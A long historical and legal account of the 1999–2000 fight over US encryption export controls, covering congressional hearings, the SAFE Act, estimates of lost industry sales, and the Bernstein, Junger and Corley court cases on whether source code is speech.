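On June 10, 1999, the day Hoffman's team published its survey, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on a bill to loosen the controls. In the printed record, *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), Senator John Ashcroft described terrorists who bought strong encryption from Siemens in Germany and used it to communicate with accomplices in the United States. Reinsch agreed that they would break no American export law and said the policy had never been meant to deal with that case. Ashcroft replied that officials kept citing exactly this threat to justify the controls.

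Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, gave a better answer. She said the agency was worried about encryption becoming ubiquitous, because many of the world's communications were still unencrypted and it depended on reading them quickly. One terrorist with strong encryption did not greatly concern the agency, since it could look for a way around that person's encryption. She also said foreign products were often less widely used, less secure and harder to use than their makers suggested.

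Her argument helps explain Clinton's 1996 finding that exporting encryption could harm national security even if comparable products "are or appear to be available" abroad. Export controls could still keep strong encryption out of American software that millions of people would use without thinking about it, even if they did little to stop a few determined enemies who could download it from Norway. However, Clinton's order gave no evidence, and McNamara offered further details only in a classified briefing, so the public could not judge how much intelligence was at stake.

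Reinsch added that if foreign availability alone decided what to control, the United States would also have to stop controlling machine tools, biotoxins and the ingredients of chemical weapons. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a buyer who was refused American encryption could download an equally strong foreign program for free. To replace an American machine tool, a buyer must find another supplier, pay for the machine and have it shipped, and the replacement may be worse.

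There is good evidence, though, that the controls affected ordinary users. In 1996 Reinsch told senators that companies had designed the vast majority of general-purpose programs with encryption to qualify for export, which usually meant keys of 40 bits or less. Netscape's browser is an even clearer case. The 128-bit version was already on sale in the United States, but outside favored sectors such as banking, the rules kept it from becoming the worldwide default until 2000.

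The delay was shortest for customers who cared most about security. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, won about half of the European internet-banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. People who didn't know or care how long their keys were had to wait for Netscape and Microsoft to provide stronger encryption. The Commerce and NSA study found that buyers of general-purpose software often didn't know it contained encryption, so they were unlikely to look for a stronger foreign version.

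Most of these people were of no interest to the NSA, but they were left with weaker protection against criminals. Schneier and colleagues similarly argued in 2016 that smart criminals would respond to compulsory backdoors by switching to foreign products, while the restrictions would mainly affect people who weren't worried enough about surveillance to bother. Reinsch hoped that some criminals and terrorists would use whatever was standard. That was plausible, since people who break the law can be as careless about software as anyone else, but no public evidence shows how often it happened.

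Senator John Kerry had long been cautious about relaxing the controls because he hoped they would slow the spread of encryption and influence what foreign customers bought. At the June hearing he cited Hoffman's figures and said he had changed his mind. He now doubted that the United States could control the market alone, and he had joined the sponsors of the bill to loosen the rules.

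## Industry, Congress and the cost of lost sales

By the time Senator Kerry changed his mind, nearly half the House had signed on to a bill to lift most of the controls. American software companies had lobbied hard for the bill. They could explain how the controls made them lose sales abroad, but had much more trouble showing how many sales they had lost.

### How a company lost a sale

Elwell (2000) wrote in *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs*, a briefing for members of Congress, that getting any export license could take several weeks and often took several months. A foreign rival without such rules could ship immediately.

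A company could avoid the wait by weakening its product for export, but then it had to support two versions or sell Americans the weaker one too. The controls could also hurt sales of products beyond encryption. A multinational buying one email system for all its offices might insist on strong encryption everywhere, and an American bidder that couldn't promise it could lose the whole contract.

Lotus Notes, an email and document-sharing program popular with large organizations, shows how far a company would go to keep such customers. In 1996 Lotus gave its international edition 64-bit keys, but the program sent 24 bits of each key along with the message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. Other eavesdroppers had to search for all 64 bits, which would have taken EFF's later machine more than six years. The NSA had to search for only 40, which would have taken the same machine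 about twelve seconds. This gave Lotus's foreign competitors a strong selling point. Lotus announced the arrangement publicly, but many Swedish officials who relied on Notes did not know about it until a newspaper reported it in 1997.

### Estimates of the loss

The most quoted estimate came from the Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobbying group made up of the chief executives of 13 large American technology companies. It concluded that the American computer industry could lose up to $30–60 billion a year by 2000, according to the House International Relations Committee's report on the House bill, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999).

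In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, published a lower figure. Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, relayed a newspaper report that the administration's policy would cost at least $35 billion over five years. Erik Olbeter, the study's main author, called the study the first systematic calculation by an organization outside the high-tech industry. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, gave the upper figure as $96 billion, or $140 billion including a key escrow system.

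The table shows the institute's range without key escrow as a yearly average. It lists both estimates alongside a 1995 study of all American export controls, which Elwell cites.

| Estimate | Controls covered | Lost sales per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Encryption | $30–60 billion by 2000 |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Encryption | $7–19 billion |
| 1995 study cited by Elwell | All US export controls | $21–27 billion most likely, $10–40 billion possible |

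The chief executives' figure is hard to believe. It puts the loss from encryption controls alone above the most likely loss from all American export controls five years earlier, including those on supercomputers and machine tools. Fast-growing computer sales could explain some of the difference, but the estimate also depends on a great many customers who rejected American encryption buying their computers elsewhere too. The chief executives' companies also wanted the controls lifted.

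The number became less reliable as people repeated it. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* stated that domestic encryption manufacturers could lose $60 billion by the end of the decade, but the chief executives had meant the whole computer industry. Encryption was too small a part of the software market for its makers to lose anywhere near that much.

The Economic Strategy Institute's range is more plausible, and its author had less at stake. But the top of the range is nearly three times the bottom, and both ends are forecasts of what foreign customers would do. The government's 1995 study found only one company with specific examples of lost sales. The true number was surely higher, since companies may not hear from customers who never ask for a quote, but nobody had a good way to count those customers. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000, before anyone could test the longer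 forecasts.

The cost to the United States as a whole is also smaller than the sales lost by companies such as Lotus. Elwell explains that engineers who would have written an exportable email program write something else instead, which is worth somewhat less. Drawing on studies of other trade restrictions, Elwell guessed that the economy loses between 5% and 35% of the value of the missing exports. Applying those percentages to the Economic Strategy Institute's range gives a rough estimate of $350 million to $6.7 billion a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the American economy in 1995.

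Industry's main worry was that American companies might permanently lose their lead if foreign products became the world standard. Elwell accepted that these long-run losses could be many times larger than the immediate ones, but thought them far more uncertain, since American income per person had grown at a steady 1.8% a year for 125 years under all sorts of trade policies. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper from 2026, still calls the evidence on what export controls cost at home limited.

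### The National Research Council's inquiry

Congress had asked the National Research Council in November 1993 for a neutral assessment of how encryption affected national security, law enforcement, business and privacy, and how the export controls affected American industry. The Defense and Commerce departments paid for the study.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) was written by a committee of 16 people who seemed likely to disagree. Kenneth Dam, a law professor at the University of Chicago, led the committee, which included a retired NSA official, a former attorney general, Lotus Notes creator Ray Ozzie, and Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who had criticized the government's encryption policy since the 1970s.

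The committee's access to classified information mattered as much as its membership, because officials defending the controls often implied that critics would agree with them if they knew what the government knew. Thirteen members had security clearances and attended classified briefings. They concluded that what they learned would matter to an official handling a specific case but was "not particularly relevant" to the general direction of policy. They could not rule out that an agency had withheld information, but several members had worked with the agencies before and heard nothing that contradicted their experience. The agencies also had a strong reason to present their best case.

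The committee judged that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harm to intelligence and police work. It wanted the government to promote encryption and to relax the export controls progressively without abolishing them. As a first step, it proposed freeing 56-bit DES for export and raising the limit over time. Tech Monitor overstated this advice, reporting that the committee wanted the controls relaxed as quickly as possible. The committee also supported pilot projects for key escrow, but opposed promoting it aggressively before anyone had experience with it.

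Dam wrote in the preface that the country faced a policy crisis, and that his committee could not even find a clear written statement of the policy. The report weakened the government's appeal to secret evidence, though it did not end the dispute. A member of Congress who wanted to vote against the NSA could now cite 13 people who had heard that evidence and still favored looser controls.

### The SAFE Act

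Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act on February 25, 1999. He counted 204 cosponsors, who together with him were 13 short of a House majority (Goodlatte, 1999). The U.S. House of Representatives hearing record lists among them Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, and the Republican leaders Dick Armey and Tom DeLay.

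The bill would have confirmed Americans' right to use and sell any encryption at home, and barred the government from making people hand over copies of their encryption keys. Companies could have exported generally available products without a license after a single technical review. Custom products would have qualified if foreign suppliers sold something comparable, or if the rules already allowed exports of equally strong encryption to foreign banks. As a concession to the police, the bill made it a separate crime to use encryption to conceal a felony, with up to five years in prison for a first offense.

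The supporters came from across the political spectrum. Americans for Computer Privacy, the lobbying group that had helped pay for Hoffman's survey, sent its executive director, Ed Gillespie, to testify in March. The antitax campaigner Grover Norquist appeared at the same hearing, and a lawyer from Human Rights Watch testified in May. CCIA (1999), a computer industry association, wrote to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee to endorse the bill. Americans for Computer Privacy was still lobbying in 2000, when it filed comments on the new rules, as did IBM, Microsoft and Citigroup (Bureau of Export Administration, *Public Comments on Encryption Rule*, 2000).

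Five House committees approved the bill, but two of them replaced it with something very different.

| Committee | Reported | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | April 27 | Approved the bill unchanged by voice vote |
| Commerce | July 2 | Approved an amended version |
| International Relations | July 19 | Approved it 33–5, with a longer technical review |
| Armed Services | July 23 | Voted 47–6 to substitute its own bill |
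| Intelligence | July 23 | Substituted its own bill by unanimous voice vote |

The House Armed Services Committee's *Protection of National Security and Public Safety Act* (1999) would have required the president to decide every six months how strong an exportable product could be. The president could also have blocked any export on national security grounds, without court review. J.C. Watts, an original sponsor of the SAFE Act, described this version as a first step toward taking the issue seriously. His comment suggests that some of the 205 members who had put their names to the SAFE Act were not fully committed to it.

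The House Intelligence Committee's *Encryption for the National Interest Act* (1999) let Americans use any encryption, but a judge could order anyone who held the means to decrypt a message to give it to investigators. The court normally had to notify the user within 90 days. The bill also set aside $75 million over four years for the FBI's technical center. The committee complained that supporters of the SAFE Act, who had told it the "genie was out of the bottle", were asking it to leave national security to the marketplace.

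Both sides used evidence selectively. The House International Relations Committee said Hoffman's survey had found over 800 strong foreign encryption products, but only about a fifth of them were strong. The House Armed Services Committee described the survey correctly, but objected that the bill would free supercomputers containing ordinary encryption from export controls, even though the International Relations version had already closed that gap.

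According to RCR Wireless' *Encryption Bill Headed to Full House*, the rewrites did not worry Goodlatte, who considered the Judiciary and International Relations committees more important. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved the bill that Kerry was now sponsoring. The Congressional Research Service records no further action on either bill.

### What the FBI and the NSA wanted

The two agencies wanted different things. NSA officials feared losing access to foreign messages that they could still read. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, whose department included the NSA, warned that decrypting a message might take too long even when it was possible. He told the House Armed Services Committee that Osama bin Laden was already using encryption, and that releasing the strongest products would "put more troops' lives at risk." McNamara said the SAFE Act would make the NSA's job difficult,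 if not impossible.

The FBI was mainly concerned with wiretaps and seized computers inside the United States, where export controls helped only indirectly. In a letter printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999), an FBI official acknowledged that the controls existed mainly to protect national security and foreign policy. Police benefited when intelligence agencies occasionally passed on information about crimes. Police mainly wanted key escrow, which the International Association of Chiefs of Police had called the best and perhaps the only way to satisfy both police and industry. In March 1999, six months after the White House had stopped insisting on key escrow, the FBI said that police groups' positions had not changed.

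Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, cited the case of Ramzi Yousef, who had taken part in the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and kept encrypted files about a plan to blow up 11 American airliners. Decrypting the files took months, and Freeh said that investigators could not have used them to stop an imminent attack. The case is good evidence that encryption can delay an investigation, but weaker evidence for export controls, because Yousef had obtained the encryption while the controls were in force.

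Goodlatte replied that encryption prevented crime, and that an ounce of it was "worth a pound of subpoenas." The International Relations Committee cited a Justice Department estimate that computer security breaches cost up to $7 billion a year. Neither side could say how many crimes encryption had prevented or how many investigations it had spoiled. The SAFE Act would have required the attorney general to start counting the spoiled investigations, but not the prevented crimes.

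### Why the White House moved first

On September 16, 1999, eight weeks after the last two committees reported, the administration announced that it would lift most of the controls itself. It may have preferred not to wait for Congress because the SAFE Act would have given the Commerce Department sole authority over exports of nonmilitary encryption, ending the formal vote that Clinton had given the Justice Department. The bill also would have prevented later administrations from restoring license requirements for products that no longer needed them. The Armed Services version left the president far more power, but the House might not have chosen it.

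By acting through regulations, the administration could satisfy most exporters while still reviewing many products before export and controlling sales of the strongest ones to foreign governments, the two powers that mattered most to the NSA. The FBI gained less, since reviewing exported products does not help investigators read a suspect's files in the United States.

To help law enforcement, the administration therefore sent Congress the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act on the day of the announcement. The bill proposed spending $80 million over four years on the FBI's technical center, about what the Intelligence Committee had suggested. It would also have set rules for obtaining keys that people had left with third parties, and helped prosecutors keep the government's decryption methods secret in court. It did not require anyone to deposit a key. Congress never passed the bill, and the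 administration relaxed export controls through regulations, which a later administration could tighten without new legislation.

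## The court cases on encryption source code as speech

While software companies lobbied Congress, Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn and Peter Junger each sued the government because they wanted to publish encryption code. They argued that export licensing violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. People who say that "code is speech" usually have these cases in mind, but the judges were more cautious than that phrase suggests.

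### Snuffle

Bernstein's program, Snuffle, turned a one-way hash function into an encryption system. A hash function converts an input of any size into an output of fixed size, and it is one-way if nobody can work out the input from the output. An encryption program can feed the secret key and some recent text into such a function and use the output to encrypt the next characters. A recipient with the same key can produce the same output and use it to recover the original characters.

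Export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which have other uses, such as detecting errors. Bernstein thought this absurd, since anyone could easily build encryption out of hash functions. The appeals judges Fletcher, Bright and Nelson (1999) recounted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that he wrote Snuffle partly to prove the point. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

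On June 30, 1992, Bernstein asked the State Department whether it controlled the source code for Snuffle and an academic paper describing the system. In August the department answered that Snuffle was a munition because it was a stand-alone algorithm, not part of a finished product, and that a commercial program containing it might not be controlled. Bernstein could not tell whether the answer covered the paper, so in July 1993 he asked about five items separately, including the paper and instructions in English for programming a computer to do what Snuffle did. The department replied that all five were munitions.

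Bernstein sued in February 1995. Four months later the department wrote that it had never meant to include the paper. The Northern District of California called it "disquieting" that officials had apparently classified an academic paper as a weapon for nearly two years and changed their minds only after a lawsuit.

### The trial judge's rulings

The government asked Judge Marilyn Hall Patel to dismiss the case because the munitions law barred courts from reviewing what officials put on the Munitions List. On April 15, 1996, Patel agreed that the court could not review the listing of Snuffle but ruled that it could decide whether the law was constitutional.

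The government also argued that exporting source code was conduct, because its purpose was to make a computer do something. Patel saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. Recipes and instruction manuals are functional too, and the First Amendment protects them. Music on a player piano roll is still speech, even though the roll directs the instrument rather than a musician. Patel also suggested that object code works as a language, although Bernstein's case concerned source code.

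On December 9, 1996, Patel ruled that the State Department's licensing scheme was unconstitutional. Clinton had just moved export controls on nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein added Commerce to the lawsuit. On August 25, 1997, the court struck down the new rules as well (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1997).

The exemption for printed code weakened the government's case. Its lawyers admitted at the hearing that a skilled person could turn a printed program into a working one in only slightly more time, so the rules mainly hindered people with poor computer skills. Patel remarked that a foreigner who threatened national security would probably make the effort to convert the code.

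Bernstein argued unsuccessfully that the president lacked the power to impose the Commerce rules. The ordinary export statute had expired, so the rules rested on a law for national emergencies. That law doesn't let the president restrict exports of "information or informational materials", including books, films and CD-ROMs, but the exemption doesn't cover items controlled for national security under the export statute. Patel interpreted those items to include ones the government added to its list later, including encryption.

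Patel also thought both sides exaggerated. Bernstein's lawyers wrote as if the consequences of speech didn't matter, and the government's lawyers wrote as if one could separate what code does from what it communicates. Her finding that source code was speech still left room to regulate encryption. Her injunction protected only Bernstein and people who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, and it was on hold during the appeal.

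### The appeals court's reasoning

On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's decision two to one. In her majority opinion, Judge Betty Fletcher treated the licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a rule that forbids speech in advance or requires official permission before publication. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment afterward. A licensing official can prevent publication without going to court, whereas a writer prosecuted after publication gets a trial before any punishment, and the public has at least had a chance to read the work.

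Fletcher relied on a Supreme Court case about newspaper racks in Lakewood, Ohio, where the mayor could refuse a permit for a rack on public property by saying it was not in the public interest. The Court let the newspaper challenge the whole ordinance without first applying for a permit, because the mayor had almost unlimited discretion and the permits were closely connected with expression. Bernstein had to show that encryption licenses met both conditions.

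The connection with expression was the harder part. Fletcher began by noting that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer can't run it directly. Cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. Harold Abelson, an MIT professor, gave the court an example. The definition of a square root doesn't explain how to find one, but an ancient method does: guess, divide the number by the guess, average the two, and repeat until the result is close enough. For the square root of 10, a first guess of 3 gives about 3.167 after one round, within 0.2% of the answer. A short program can state this method exactly, and another programmer can learn the method by reading it.

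The government replied that code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine without telling the user anything. Fletcher answered that this argument blurred the line between source code and object code, and implied that even "one drop" of direct functionality would remove First Amendment protection. She added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would hardly give the government the power to license speech.

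The government's discretion was easier to show, because Commerce could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave officials no more specific guidance. The government promised not to discriminate against particular ideas, but such a promise does not cure a licensing scheme that allows officials to do so. The majority also cited a passage in which the National Research Council reported that software companies had told it they were in effect at the mercy of the export officials, and so had a strong reason not to criticize the process in public.

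The remaining question was whether the scheme had enough safeguards to be valid anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court had required three:

- The censor must decide within a short, specified time.
- The applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a court.
- The censor must go to court to suppress the work, and must prove the case there.

Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time". The applicant could not challenge the department's decision in court. The scheme therefore lacked the first two safeguards, and the majority did not decide whether it needed the third.

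Under this reasoning, Commerce could have tried again with rules that set specific criteria and firm deadlines and let judges review refusals. A court would then have had to decide whether the controls themselves, not just the procedure, restricted too much speech.

The government also did not use its strongest defense. The Supreme Court has suggested that a prior restraint may be valid if publication would directly and immediately endanger national security. In 1971, one justice described the necessary harm as "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Government lawyers did not claim that publishing encryption code would do that kind of damage, so the panel never considered how much evidence they would have needed.

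### What the panel left open

The majority emphasized that its holding was narrow. It said that much software is surely not expressive, and it did not choose between the two tests that courts apply to laws burdening speech. Strict scrutiny, the more demanding test, usually applies when a law targets what people say. The government must then show that it has a compelling reason and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that have another purpose and affect speech incidentally. It requires that purpose to be important and gives the government more freedom in how to pursue it.

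The majority also did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code. Bernstein had not submitted any, and the court had no evidence that cryptographers used it to express ideas. The decision would still have freed Bernstein to publish object code, because the rules dealt with source code, object code and hardware together, and the majority refused to rewrite them line by line to save the parts that might be valid.

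Judge Myron Bright joined the majority because programmers communicate with one another in source code. He wrote separately to acknowledge that the code also controls computers and that the First Amendment does not protect that function, and to suggest that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine. He argued that most people who download it want to protect their messages and have no interest in discussing how it works, and that few of them could understand any of it. Because the rules covered hardware as well as software but exempted printed articles, he thought the rules were probably aimed at what encryption does. Patel had cited the same exemption as evidence that the rules were irrational.

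Nelson accepted that academics use source code to explain their ideas, and he would have sent the case back for Patel to decide whether the rules were unconstitutional as applied to Bernstein. The three judges therefore disagreed less about Bernstein's own work than about whether his case could invalidate the rules for everyone.

### How the ruling disappeared

The decision never took effect. The government asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of eleven judges, and on September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit granted the request and withdrew the May opinion. Two weeks earlier, the White House had announced that it would relax the controls, a change many people credit partly to the lawsuit. The new rules came out on January 14, 2000, before the larger panel heard the case.

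The court asked both sides whether it should now return the case to Patel. In a *Letter Brief* (2000), Bernstein's lawyer, Cindy Cohn, agreed that it should. Cohn wrote that the new rules did not appear to affect Bernstein's scientific work, although Bernstein still doubted that they were clear or constitutional. The government wanted the court to cancel Patel's injunction, but Cohn offered only to leave it on hold. She asked why the injunction mattered to the government if it no longer meant to enforce the old rules against Bernstein.

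According to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a case history from a database of civil-rights lawsuits, the case returned to the trial court on April 11, 2000. Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002, arguing that the relaxed rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing that October, Justice Department lawyer Anthony Coppolino said the government would not enforce several parts of the rules. Researchers working together at a conference would not have to email officials whenever they changed an algorithm, and commercial book publishers did not need licenses.

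Patel then dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes Patel as saying that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

Bernstein's lawsuit continued for three years after the rules of 2000 overtook the dispute about the old ones, and it ended with a judgment for the government. Some later accounts say that the parties settled, or that the new rules made the case moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, but neither is quite right. Clearinghouse gives the reason for the judgment as lack of standing, meaning Bernstein had not shown that the rules harmed him. His website, cr.yp.to, says the case was not ripe, meaning he had sued too early. Both describe the same problem, since the government had promised to leave him alone. The date of the judgment is less clear. Clearinghouse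 puts it on July 8, 2003, whereas McCullagh (2003) reported it as news on October 15, the day of Bernstein's press release.

Bernstein got most of what he wanted in practice, but his victory in the appeals court is not binding precedent. A lawyer can still quote Fletcher's reasoning to persuade a judge, but the judge is free to ignore it. Patel's opinions were never binding on other judges, because she wrote them as a trial judge.

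### Karn and Junger

Karn had lost in Washington less than four weeks before Patel first ruled for Bernstein. The State Department had let Karn export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the source code printed in it. Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's challenge to the disk's classification because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Richey did consider Karn's free-speech claim but rejected it, along with a claim that it was arbitrary to treat the disk and the book differently.

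Richey was willing to assume that the First Amendment protected the code, but he still ruled for the government. He reasoned that it was controlling the disk for what a computer could do with it, not for any idea in it. He therefore applied a form of intermediate scrutiny from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about draft-card burning. Under that test, a restriction is valid if the government has the power to impose it, it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it limits speech no more than that interest requires. Richey accepted the president's judgment about national security and complained that Karn had brought a political dispute to court.

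In the spring of 1996, two judges considered similar code under the same rules, and both were prepared to treat it as speech. They reached different results largely because Patel went on to ask whether officials could require a license, while Richey asked whether the government had a good enough reason to control the disk. Karn appealed, but the appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the Commerce Department had taken over the controls.

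Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to put encryption programs on a website. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Commerce Department classified four of his programs as controlled. It told him he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, but would need a license for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. Instead of applying for a license, Junger challenged the rules in court. In 1998 the trial judge ruled against him, finding that in the overwhelming majority of cases, people export source code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas."

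On April 4, 2000, the appeals court reversed that ruling. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) wrote for all three judges that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. The court compared source code to a musical score, which many people also can't read.

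Under the court's reasoning, a program's function helps determine how far the government may restrict it, but not whether it is speech. The judges indicated that intermediate scrutiny would apply and accepted that national security can outweigh free speech. They also said that the government must show that the harm it fears is real and that its rule would actually reduce that harm.

The judges did not apply that test to the export rules, so Junger won only the right to continue his case. Commerce had changed the rules in January, and the Sixth Circuit told the trial court to examine the new version and decide whether Junger could still challenge it as a whole. The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* called the ruling a great day for programmers. The ACLU had represented Junger and had good reason to be pleased, since this opinion, unlike the one in Bernstein's case,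 still stands.

### A program that a court could ban

The next important case concerned DVDs rather than exports. Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online produced DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program on its website with an article about it. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans distributing tools for getting around such protection.

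The trial judge ordered Corley to remove the program and to stop linking to other sites that offered it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the whole order. It agreed with Corley that the First Amendment covers computer code, and went further than the Bernstein panel on object code. The judges wrote that a novel written entirely in 1s and 0s would have the same protection as one in English.

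The judges nevertheless thought that DeCSS had both a speech part and a nonspeech part. A recipe has no effect until a person reads it, understands it and decides to cook, but someone who knows nothing about programming can run DeCSS and put a copied film on the internet within minutes. Congress had targeted that capability rather than anything Corley wanted to tell his readers, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny. The studios' interest in preventing piracy was substantial, and the judges saw no way to stop people from using the program while leaving Corley free to distribute it.

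In Corley's case, unlike Bernstein's, Congress had written a general ban and a judge enforced it after a trial. No official had unlimited discretion to decide whose code could be published. The procedural defects for which the encryption rules were struck down in 1999 therefore did not arise, and the court in Corley's case could consider directly whether the government may keep a program off the internet because of what it does.

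| Case | Did the First Amendment cover the code? | Result | Status of the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn, 1996 | Assumed for the sake of argument | The government could control the disk | Trial-court ruling, not binding elsewhere |
| Bernstein, 1999 | Yes, for source code as cryptographers use it | Licensing scheme invalid | Withdrawn |
| Junger, 2000 | Yes, for source code | Trial court to consider the new rules | Binding in four states, including Ohio and Michigan |
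| Corley, 2001 | Yes, but the code also had a nonspeech part | Ban on posting and linking upheld | Binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont |

The slogan is therefore accurate for source code, since no appeals court in these cases held that source code falls outside the First Amendment. But none of the courts said that the government can never stop someone from publishing code, which is what people usually mean by the slogan. Bernstein won because the government's licensing system was flawed. Corley had to take down code that the court accepted was partly speech.

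### Padlocks and public debate

Orin Kerr, a specialist in computer-crime law, thought the courts were too quick to call code speech. The Sixth Circuit had protected Junger's programs on the grounds that source code is a way of exchanging ideas about programming. In *Are We Overprotecting Code?* (2000), Kerr objected that almost any object can convey ideas about objects of its kind. A locksmith may learn more about padlocks by examining one than by reading a book about them, so the court's reasoning would seem to extend First Amendment protection to padlocks too.

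This objection can be answered for source code, which differs from a padlock because people write it for others to read. They write it in a language, with names and comments that the computer doesn't need. The objection is much stronger against object code, which programmers normally produce with a compiler and rarely read. An expert can learn from a compiled program by taking it apart, but this is also true of a padlock.

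Robert Post, then a law professor at Berkeley, also thought the courts were asking the wrong question. In *Encryption Source Code and the First Amendment* (2000), he argued that the ability to convey an idea is not enough to earn First Amendment protection, because many things that governments routinely regulate can convey ideas. In his view, the First Amendment protects the ways people take part in public debate, such as newspapers, films and scholarly journals, so courts should ask whether the government is interfering with that debate. Source code is part of the debate when Bernstein publishes it for other cryptographers to discuss, but the same code is a product when a company sends it to a customer who only wants to encrypt files.

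Post's account fits the facts better than a rule that code is always or never speech. It explains why both Fletcher, who was thinking of cryptographers, and Nelson, who was thinking of customers, sound right. It also applies to padlocks, since people who buy them from a locksmith aren't taking part in a public debate.

Studying a program is harder to separate from using it when the file is on an open website, where a student may download it to study and the next visitor may run it. A rule that stops the second person will usually stop the first as well. Judges would have to decide which use matters more, and the answer might depend on whether people can discuss the idea properly without the working program. That question was easy for Snuffle, which was four pages long and didn't work without an added part, but it is much harder for model weights, which nobody writes by hand or can read as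 text.

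## The 1999 decision and the rules of 2000

On September 16, 1999, senior officials met reporters at the White House to explain why American companies would soon be able to sell strong encryption almost anywhere. Earlier that year, some of them had told Congress that this would be dangerous. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), a reporter asked John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, what had changed. Hamre answered that the bills in Congress would have removed any "meaningful" technical review of products and any reports on where they went, while the new policy kept both. The SAFE Act did provide for one technical review, but Hamre evidently didn't consider it meaningful.

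### What the White House announced

The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) set out three principles. Companies would submit each product for a single technical review before selling it abroad. They would report their exports afterward. The government would still be able to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, and to "nations of concern".

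William Reinsch of the Commerce Department said one of the main purposes of the review was to decide whether a product was a retail item or a custom one, which officials could not tell by looking at a diskette. Hamre also wanted technical information from the review, and complained that companies too often sent marketing material instead. When a reporter asked why the government cared where a product went after it left the country, Hamre said the agencies needed to know what people were using so that they could develop tools to deal with it. The NSA would no longer be able to keep strong encryption from most foreign users, but it would learn a good deal from the reviews about what American companies were selling.

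Another reporter asked why sales to governments would still need licenses. Commerce Secretary William Daley began to talk about foreign policy, and Hamre interrupted: "Because we insisted on it."

The officials disliked the word "relaxation". Hamre called the policy a very different approach, with simple rules instead of complicated exceptions for particular countries, industries and key lengths. Attorney General Janet Reno said in her prepared remarks that the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls", but when a reporter asked whether it relaxed restrictions on encryption, she said no. She also acknowledged that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result of the policy.

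The plan also meant that foreign nationals would no longer need an export license to work on encryption for American firms in the United States, according to a White House fact sheet (1999).

### The January rule

The administration had promised regulations by December 15. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) issued them on January 14, 2000, and they took effect the same day. Under the new rules, key length, which had dominated the dispute for a decade, mattered much less than the type of product and who was buying it.

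| Product | Who could receive it without a license | What the exporter had to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Most encryption products, any key length | Individuals, companies and other non-government users | Submit the product for one review |
| Retail products, any key length | Anyone, including governments | Submit the product and have BXA classify it as retail |
| Published source code | Anyone | Send BXA the web address or a copy |
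| Non-retail products for a foreign government | Nobody | Apply for a license |

None of this relief extended to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, the seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism.

If BXA had not objected within 30 days of receiving a complete request, the company could start shipping to non-government customers. BXA said it would use the review to classify products, not to delay or block sales. This was a large change from the old munitions license, for which the State Department had no deadline.

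BXA defined a government customer as a national, regional or local agency, a government research institute, or a state company that made or sold military items. The definition excluded telephone companies, banks, universities and hospitals. This mostly solved the problem of state-owned telephone companies, which reporters had raised in September. A telephone company could buy any reviewed product for its own use, but it needed a license to use a non-retail product to provide a service specifically for a government.

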